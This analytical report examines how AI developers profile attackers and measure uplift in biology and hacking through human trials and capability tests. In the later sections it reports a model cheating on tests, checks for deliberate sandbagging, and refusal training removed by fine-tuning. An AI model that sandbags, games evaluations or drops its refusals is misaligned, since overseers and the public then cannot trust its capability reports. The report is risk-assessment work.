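Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) shows how its description of the stronger attacker has changed. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. It revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and the July version refers to a well-funded programme with expert staff. Anthropic says it wants to focus on teams that attackers could realistically have. The new description seems better because it applies to anyone with those resources, whether or not a government backs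 them.

The strongest attackers in Anthropic's policy are users backed by top-tier states, yet it recommends only roughly RAND's security level 4 against them. RAND designed that level to stop attackers in its OC4 category, and it places the top-priority operations of the most capable states in OC5. Anthropic partly explains this gap by saying it would base requirements on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and that developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. The limit on attackers' capability therefore depends on an assumption about their intent. A state could abandon an agreement within days, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that fully protecting research ideas at the two highest security levels might take years.

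Insiders are the clearest omission. Until May 2025, Anthropic's security standard for models that might help novices build weapons explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called this a minor revision. The experts RAND interviewed generally considered insiders a significant risk. In 2025, other experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated recruitment, blackmail and similar methods as highly feasible for attackers in every tier. Cost may explain the exclusion, since violent insiders were the most expensive attackers for nuclear plants to defend against.

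The table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy has no row for cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how skilled a hacker the company has in mind. METR lists cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version covered. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks.

Google DeepMind leaves well-resourced groups out of its weapons threshold. It argues that the people a model would help most with weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal the model as an OC3 group might. It is plausible that these people would gain the most, because a state laboratory already has experts. But the argument assumes that whoever makes the weapon must also steal the model. Criminals could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked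 irreversibly.

OpenAI has a lower threshold for models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and a higher one for models that enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. The descriptions Zhang collected from its policy mention no state, budget or deadline. States may be missing because OpenAI concentrates on "net new" risks, among other criteria, and some states can already make such weapons. A model also reaches the higher threshold if it can complete all the engineering for a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment, in which case the attacker's skill hardly matters.

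Magic, a developer of coding models, gives the most complete sketch of the four, specifying the attacker's education, deadline and budget. The attacker is an undergraduate who does not fit any one RAND tier, because they work alone, as in OC2, but have the budget of OC3. The sketch leaves out teams and states. The budget is spent on computing, though, so Magic did consider an attacker who buys work from AI models instead of hiring people.

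### Building a complete profile

Zhang's six attributes are meant to replace such labels. Each has a scale of named tiers with criteria that an outsider could check:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts in ordinary interfaces | Makes breakthroughs that change what is possible | A standard vocabulary for sharing intelligence on hackers |
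| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire expertise |
| Organisation | One person or a few without a leader | An institution of 100 or more | A study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large purpose-built facilities | A model for analysing computer intrusions |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks and current prices |
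| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Records of terrorist planning and of intrusions |

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a small criminal group that hacks for money. It has these tiers:

- **Skill with AI: 3 of 5.** The group can build tools and automated workflows around a model but does not retrain it.
- **Knowledge: 2 of 5.** They understand the basic concepts and can follow instructions, but know little about their target.
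- **Organisation: 2 of 5.** Five people work under an informal leader.
- **Infrastructure: 3 of 4.** They have commercial hacking tools and rented servers.
- **Money: 3 of 5.** They can spend between $50,000 and $1 million.
- **Time: 2 of 5.** They want results in one to seven days.

Testers can use the profile to decide what to measure. These criminals can already run software, so testers would learn little from a programming quiz. The criminals lack knowledge of the victim, so the test should measure whether the model speeds up their research on a target and lets them use methods that would normally require more expertise. Zhang suggests running the test over several connected sessions to reflect a team that shares work over a few days.

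The budget also matters. Suppose a model succeeds at one step of the attack in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A tester who stops after five attempts has a 10% chance of seeing a success. The criminals can pay for 100 attempts with $5,000, a tenth of the minimum budget in their tier, and would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

Zhang's other example is a lone graduate researcher with a radical ideology, access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. This researcher needs help with planning and logistics, not basic knowledge, even though "moderately capable" could describe both the researcher and the criminals. Testers who used second-year students as stand-ins would measure help that the researcher does not need.

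Even these two examples do not quite fit the tiers. Zhang describes the criminals' skill with AI as intermediate but puts them in the advanced tier. He also puts their rented servers in a tier for people who own and control their infrastructure. He places the researcher, who has barely used AI beyond consumer chatbots, in the tier for people who run their own models. If the creator of the scale can place an attacker one tier too high, testers at different companies probably will too, though they would at least be able to see where they disagree.

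### How reviewers score the policies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria. One criterion covers elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test. It measures whether a developer justifies its methods as a match for what real attackers would try. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five developers zero.

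OpenAI's high score is a little odd, given how little it says about its attackers. It aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", but that level is far lower for a lone terrorist than for a military laboratory. The reviewers credited it for describing its methods well, but an outsider could not work out from the policy how many attempts or how much money a test should allow. Anthropic and Microsoft lost points for not giving figures.

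The reviewers acknowledge that the scores involve subjective judgment and measure only whether a commitment is written down, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The scores apply to policies from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy completely.

### What past attacks say about the profiles

Terrorist plots are a rough test of the budgets in these policies. Zhang converts the costs of past attacks to 2026 dollars. In a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million producing sarin, the nerve agent it used to attack Tokyo in 1995.

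The typical plot would fit almost any of the developers' profiles. Aum Shinrikyo, a private group, had far more money, and Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" probably do not include it. Anthropic's profile of a programme with "millions of dollars" might include it, depending on how many millions the company means. RAND puts well-resourced terrorists in OC3, with a budget of up to $1 million, but that budget covers one operation to steal weights, not a whole weapons programme.

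There is less information about how long attackers take. Of 1,360 cases in a database of American terrorism, only 272 contained usable dates. About 5% of those attackers planned for less than a day and a fifth for ten days or less, while 98% finished within three years. For hacking, Zhang uses figures from the security firm Mandiant. In its 2025 investigations, intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, and about 12% had been there for more than six months. These figures leave out the preparation before a break-in, so the attackers took longer overall, and a test that lasts one afternoon would represent few of them.

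In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

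That description fits RAND's lower tiers, whose methods ordinary security can mostly stop. But persistent attackers are dangerous even without new skills. If a company's defences stop 99.9% of attempts, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 18% with 200 attempts and 86% with 2,000. A threat model that limits how skilled attackers are assumed to be, but not how often they can try, would not account for this increase in risk.

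Anthropic's conclusion that AI has narrowed the gap between individuals and state-sponsored groups is compatible with the British centre's account, though it sounds more alarming. It concerns who can use the techniques that the centre described.

When profiling attackers, a developer may assume they have to get past the filters and account checks on its own service. Someone with an open model faces neither, and someone with a resold account may avoid the identity check. Zhang's infrastructure attribute could capture these differences, but most of the descriptions in the policies cover skill and resources, with little about access.

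### Why detected attacks give only a floor

The British centre could judge only the attacks it knew about, and the most skilled attackers are probably the hardest to detect. Suppose ordinary criminals carry out 900 attacks and elite groups carry out 100. If defenders detect half of the criminals' attacks and 2% of the elite groups', they would record 450 criminal attacks and two elite ones. Elite groups would appear to be responsible for 0.4% of attacks when their true share is 10%.

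RAND has some evidence that real records are skewed in this way. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Most long-running intrusions by advanced groups last for years before discovery. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that American spy agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Anyone who in 2012 had used public incidents to estimate the agencies' activity would have been badly wrong.

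Detected attacks therefore show only the minimum that attackers can do with AI. The claim that AI-assisted attacks are not novel is good evidence about the attacks companies face every day, but weak evidence about what a state has done with AI inside a network where it remains undetected.

### How AI makes the tiers out of date

RAND defined its tiers in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026. The definitions do not mention AI tools. An OC2 attacker has one person working for several weeks, or about one person-month, while an OC3 attacker has roughly 40 person-months. If AI made the OC2 attacker 40 times as productive, that one person could do as much work as an OC3 attacker used to. This would take a little over five years if productivity doubled every year, and less than three if it doubled every six months.

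The attack on the signature scheme HAWK shows that headcount can be a poor measure of an attacker's capability. It took one researcher and an AI model about 60 hours and $100,000. The headcount and time would suggest OC1, but the cost would suggest OC3. Few attackers could have done the same at the time because Anthropic had restricted access to its strongest model, but restrictions on one company's model protect only temporarily if other developers catch up.

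Attackers can also buy more with the same budget than they used to. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they could process more text, which costs more. A budget of $10,000 that once paid for some software and servers now also pays for many hours of skilled work by a model, and for more hours as prices fall.

RAND's definitions, read carefully, avoid part of this problem. A tier covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of a given team, so a lone hacker who matches ten professionals belongs in OC3. This standard still holds when the examples go out of date, provided everyone imagines the ten professionals with the tools of 2024. If the professionals also have AI, the standard rises with the attackers' capabilities, and a security level that was sufficient against OC3 in 2024 may no longer be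 enough.

The baseline for judging a model's help can rise each time a new model comes out. Two developers partly solve this problem by including a fixed date in their weapons thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Attacker profiles could also specify a date.

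AI can give a criminal knowledge and labour, but it can't provide legal cover, a wiretap on a telephone network or an employee willing to steal. The last three separate OC4 and OC5 from the lower tiers, so AI will probably narrow the gap between a hobbyist and a crime syndicate faster than the gap between a syndicate and a major intelligence agency.

Few developers seem prepared to track such changes. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on monitoring risks outside their own models, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of getting dangerous help from a model. Google DeepMind scored 50%. Meta scored 25% for noting that lack of money may become less of a barrier to misuse. A developer that tests only its own newest model could miss that an older, open model has already made the attacker it assumes stronger.

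### Should developers publish detailed profiles?

Zhang wants developers to describe their attackers with all six attributes before they run any tests, and then to report how each test reflected those attributes. An independent body would check both the description and the report, and record the results in a public register. Describing attackers in advance would keep a company from waiting for the results and then choosing an attacker who had failed. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason.

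He supports this with an example from finance, where six agencies rate companies on their environmental and social record. The correlations between their ratings range from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence arises because the agencies consider different attributes. Investors who compare two such ratings may think the agencies disagree about a company when they have measured different things. AI tests could easily have the same problem. Shared attributes would show where developers' assumptions differ, without forcing them to plan for the same attackers.

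One objection to detailed profiles is that they look more exact than the evidence allows. Five attributes have five tiers each and a sixth has four, which makes 12,500 possible attackers, and a developer can test against only a few. Zhang calls the highest money tier preliminary because there is so little data. A vague label avoids implying that anyone has measured the attacker, but it does not make a test more accurate. Testers still have to choose participants, a budget and a deadline, and without a profile nobody else learns what they chose. Zhang also allows a range of tiers where the evidence is weak, which shows the uncertainty better than a single tier would.

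A more serious objection is that attackers can learn from a published profile what the defence does not cover. Any intelligence service can read in Anthropic's change log that the company's security standard does not extend to insiders working for a state. Recruiting an employee then looks more promising than hacking. The profile is less useful to a lone amateur, who still lacks the skills and staff of a specialist team.

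AI developers could publish only an outline of the attacker, as nuclear regulators do, with a date and an approximate tier for each attribute. They could give auditors the exact budget, the number of attempts and any attackers they have excluded. Zhang accepts that some details would have to stay out of the public register. The public would have to trust the auditors about which attackers were excluded, so the auditors should be able to say publicly when they think an exclusion is unreasonable. In 2025 none of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, according to Stelling and colleagues.

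## Trials of how much AI adds to what people can do

Once a developer has described the attacker it worries about, it can recruit people who resemble that attacker and measure how much an AI model helps them. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to use a model and others to use only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Without random assignment, the most able or enthusiastic people might choose the model and make it look more helpful than it is.

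Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that need similar knowledge or skill. Participants might answer questions about laboratory problems or produce a virus that doesn't cause disease. Some developers instead ask participants to write attack plans.

These trials were rare until recently. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven major developers, Anthropic, had reported one. Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people in each group, who spent up to two days on a written plan.

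### Novices answering biology questions

In February 2026, researchers from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley published a much longer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed the six attributes for attacker profiles.) Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer coding task each, either with or without AI.

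Novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and just over 17% with it, so their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which people often mistakenly describe as being four times as accurate. Starting from 5%, the upper end of the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 27%.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts using the internet averaged 22%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores for comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate their ability.

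AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Both groups received the key research paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the hard part of the task, which was finding the paper.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%, so those novices would have done better by copying the models' answers. A threat model that took 25% as the attacker's ability would assume that attackers use AI as badly as these participants did. It would also rely on a very small sample, since only ten novices answered the written questions.

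### How the design determines which attacker a trial represents

Researchers decide which attacker a trial represents mainly by choosing its participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon with unusually clear rules for this. For tasks about chemical weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not hold a degree in the field. The results therefore apply to people with a little training, not to complete beginners or working chemists.

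Skill with AI matters as well. In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and asked for a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise had no group without AI, so it didn't measure uplift, but it suggests that a trial of people new to AI could miss much of what a model can add.

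A trial's time limit should match how long the assumed attacker would have. Researchers also have to decide whether to remove the model's safeguards. Results with the safeguards on apply to an ordinary user, while results without them apply to someone who has stolen the model or found a reliable way past its filters.

Choosing the comparison group takes just as much thought. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023, which keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed. If each of four successive models makes people 20% more successful than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the four together roughly double the success rate.

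### Novices in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All participants could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology.

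The organisers provided a laboratory and safety training but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

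AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

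The five people who succeeded without AI show that some novices can learn these techniques in eight weeks from websites and videos. But they had a working laboratory and the right materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Most forecasters expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. RAND's attacker tiers and many developers' risk assessments also rest on expert judgment, and these errors are a reason to check such judgments against trials where possible.

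### Why written and hands-on results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from AI, while Hong and colleagues found no clear one, although both studied novices using models from about the same period. One reason is that Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work, which takes physical skill. Participants had to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they were healthy, and these skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

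Novices also find it hard to notice a model's mistakes. When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. A wrong answer can ruin days of work in a laboratory, whereas on a written test it loses one mark. Of the 53 people with AI who managed to grow the cells, only four completed all three tasks.

Some participants may have used AI poorly. For instance, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. But people who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

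Hands-on trials come closer to measuring what a novice can do than written tests, which measure what a novice can find out. But a hands-on trial can still overestimate or underestimate what a novice can do. Active Site made the work easier than a real project by supplying the equipment and dividing the work into separate tasks. It also made the work harder by barring participants from asking other people for help or studying at home. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

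### Attack plans in developers' own trials

Amazon had 527 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks while playing an attacker with a fixed budget. In three of the four areas, the attacker acted alone and had $7,500. One group used only the internet, and another used an unreleased Amazon model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

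Gupta and colleagues had set strict criteria in advance. The model had to improve a score by at least 10% of the scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and no score exceeded the thresholds when the test was repeated.

The graders also judged the model's instructions to be expert-level in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, but neither area met the criteria for uplift. A model can give excellent advice and still add little if people can find similar advice with a search engine.

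Such strict criteria prevent false alarms, but they also make real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. So although uplift wasn't confirmed in the other three areas, it may still have occurred there.

Amazon compared average scores, which can hide the plans that matter most. One excellent plan among 45 hardly changes the average, but a single capable attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

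Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with more highly trained participants, who were biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for 10 who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

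Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors. Working without a biologist, the model averaged 4.0 errors per attempt over five attempts, so the biologists do not seem to have added much. The groups were small, with six people in the internet-only group. Anthropic also notes that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. This time, a single plan would have been enough to cause concern if graders judged it both credible and much improved by the model, but none of the ten plans met this criterion. The criterion is better than an average for setting a bound because it concerns the most successful participant.

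### Novices and technical users attempting cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on hacking, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Half of the participants could use AI models from 2025.

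Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical users. The differences in completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. With 40 people in each group and completion rates around 50%, for example, the 95% interval for an 18-point difference would run from about −4 to 40 points.

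Novices gained most on the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. In an earlier study by Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), novices completed 22% more phases of an attack with AI, while experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. It is plausible that AI helps novices more than experts, but these two studies are weak evidence for it.

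The models in the RAND trial still had safeguards. Half of the participants with access to the models were refused help at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times. The results therefore describe someone who uses an ordinary service and sometimes has to keep asking after a refusal. An attacker using an open model without safeguards would lose less time to refusals.

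### Reading a trial as a bound

A designer setting a limit on what an attacker can do needs to know how much the attacker might achieve, so the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than the average. By the rule of three, if none of 30 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 10%. At that rate, about 100 of 1,000 similar people would succeed.

The table gives more exact limits at the same 95% confidence, including one for a trial with a few successes.

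| Successes | Observed rate | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 1% |
| 4 of 77 | 5.2% | 11.5% |

The first row applies to Anthropic's trial of catastrophic scenarios. If the ten biologists were typical of their profession, up to a quarter of biologists like them might have produced a plan that met the criterion. The result is reassuring about the typical biologist with a PhD, but a designer could not use it to rule out that the most capable tenth would succeed.

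The last row applies to the novices with AI in the laboratory trial. Their limit of 11.5% describes how able they are, not how much AI adds, which is estimated by the ratio, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Developers' policies mostly depend on how much AI adds, which is harder to measure because both groups' success rates are uncertain. A designer who wants to know whether the defence will hold needs to know how able attackers are, because the harm to victims is the same whether or not the attackers learned from AI.

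A trial can also be too small to detect a change that matters. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the real rates were far lower. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

This problem is worst for long procedures, where small improvements multiply. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and AI raises the chance of completing each step from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises two and a half times, from about 3% to 8%. Researchers would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They can learn more from a smaller trial by tracking every step, as Hong and colleagues did.

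Even the upper end of an interval applies only to people like the participants, using the same models for the same length of time. Attackers may be more persistent than paid volunteers, or better at using AI. A trial of novices doesn't show how much AI would help experts, who can spot a model's errors and may need help with different problems. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped to lead the laboratory trial, expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new.

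### When new models arrive before the results

A rigorous trial takes much longer than a developer usually waits between training a model and releasing it. Four people spent more than a year setting up the laboratory trial. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results followed about six months after it ended.

The cyber trial became outdated even faster. RAND published it on 28 May 2026 and a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), on 25 June. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking.

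Participants in the earlier trial almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours with chatbots from August 2025. A developer who used that result to estimate the limit on what novices could do would have set it far too low for April 2026. The follow-up had no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense, but a novice who only has to install a program and ask can do at least what the program does. The simulated targets also had no defenders trying to detect the attack, so real targets might be harder.

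Laboratory skills may change more slowly, because a novice still has to do the work by hand. After learning the result of the laboratory trial, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the group with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected after their first forecast was too high, and such predictions can fail quickly once a model can do the whole task, as happened with hacking.

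METR proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside the quicker automated tests that developers already run on each model. Researchers could use the trials to check what a test score means for real people. If decisions required constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants and give each new group the latest models. Cost should not prevent this, since the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for one widely used set of biology questions. METR considers skilled staff the main shortage.

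Under this plan, developers would sometimes release a model before anyone had tested it with people. METR accepts this only if the developer can tighten the safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards later, so it would have to finish the trial before release or assume that the model provides substantial uplift.

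Another response is to skip trials that are unlikely to change a decision. Anthropic says it may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier. This saves time for more important trials, but small improvements could add up without anyone measuring the total. A developer should therefore set the date of the next trial in advance.

METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. It would help to decide beforehand which trial results would trigger their use. If a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are only judgments, but a developer could use them to choose its trigger.

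## Tests of how capable an untrusted model could be

Developers can run automated tests on a model within days, without recruiting human participants, so these tests supply most of the early evidence about a new model. The tester gives the model tasks, such as explaining why a laboratory experiment failed or breaking into a practice server, and counts how many it completes. The score is a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone who tries harder may get more out of it.

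A test gives a floor on a model's ability, and how close that floor comes to the true ability depends on elicitation. A vague prompt, a short time limit or a missing tool can make a model fail a task it could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports an extreme example involving gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights the company planned to publish. The release version scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the company's estimate for human experts, about 20%.

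Test scores alone can't show whether a model is sandbagging, or failing on purpose. METR looked for sandbagging before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results could be misleading. This is much better evidence than a score, but it depends on OpenAI's honesty and on the model writing down what it is really doing. METR expects that extending the approach to more capable models will take a lot of work.

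The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating. Cheating is the main exception to the rule that a score is a minimum estimate of a model's ability, because a model that looks up the answer gets credit for an ability it may not have. For its hacking tests, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. A score is also weak evidence of how a model would do on other kinds of tasks, which may be much harder than those in the test.

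### Counting attempts

Testers can raise the floor cheaply by letting the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the small criminal group that could pay for 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. It would need 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

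The problem is worse if the tester never sees a success. By the rule of three, 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So to rule out a successful attack, a tester has to make far more attempts than the attacker will.

Suppose the tester wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with k attempts has less than a 10% chance. At exactly 10%, (1 − p)^k = 0.9. The tester needs n failures in a row, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing gives

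n / k = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28

For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means about 2,800 failures in a row. This may be practical for a short question, but hardly for a task that takes the model a day.

The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. A model that scores 2% on 100 tasks might have a 2% chance of solving each, or it might always solve two of them and never the other 98, in which case further attempts add nothing. Measuring how the score rises with the number of attempts is safer. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss on professional-level hacking exercises and fitted a curve to the results. Wallace and colleagues estimate from that curve that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them.

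Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group that searches published code for weaknesses on its own computers, but would probably deter anyone who wants to go unnoticed on a live system. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A hacker soon finds out whether a program has broken into a server, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols can't tell which one works. OpenAI had several copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores. Repeated attempts therefore probably help hackers more than they help people who want a biological weapon.

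### Further training by OpenAI

People who download a model's weights can train it further as well as prompt it, so OpenAI did both to gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. This is an unusually clear limit on an attacker's capabilities, and it excludes any state with its own leading AI laboratory.

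OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying, which reduced its refusals of dangerous requests to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored slightly higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, the two models scored about the same on average. The hacking version improved so little that chance could explain the difference. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without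 hints.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its lower threshold, "High". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking even after the extra training. The margin in biology was probably thin, since OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent model as High.

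These tests are more convincing than ordinary ones because OpenAI had better training methods than almost any attacker. If it could not get the model to a dangerous level, a criminal group with the same weights would probably fail too. But the result does not set an upper limit on what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small training dataset and simple tools, and that an attacker might add back biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence against this last worry, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology-related data, did no better at biology than gpt-oss.

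OpenAI also tested how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do with models they can download. On most biology tests, at least one other open model did about as well. OpenAI had not given those rivals any extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss would add. A larger problem is that every developer can argue that its own model adds little, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could end at a dangerous level of capability.

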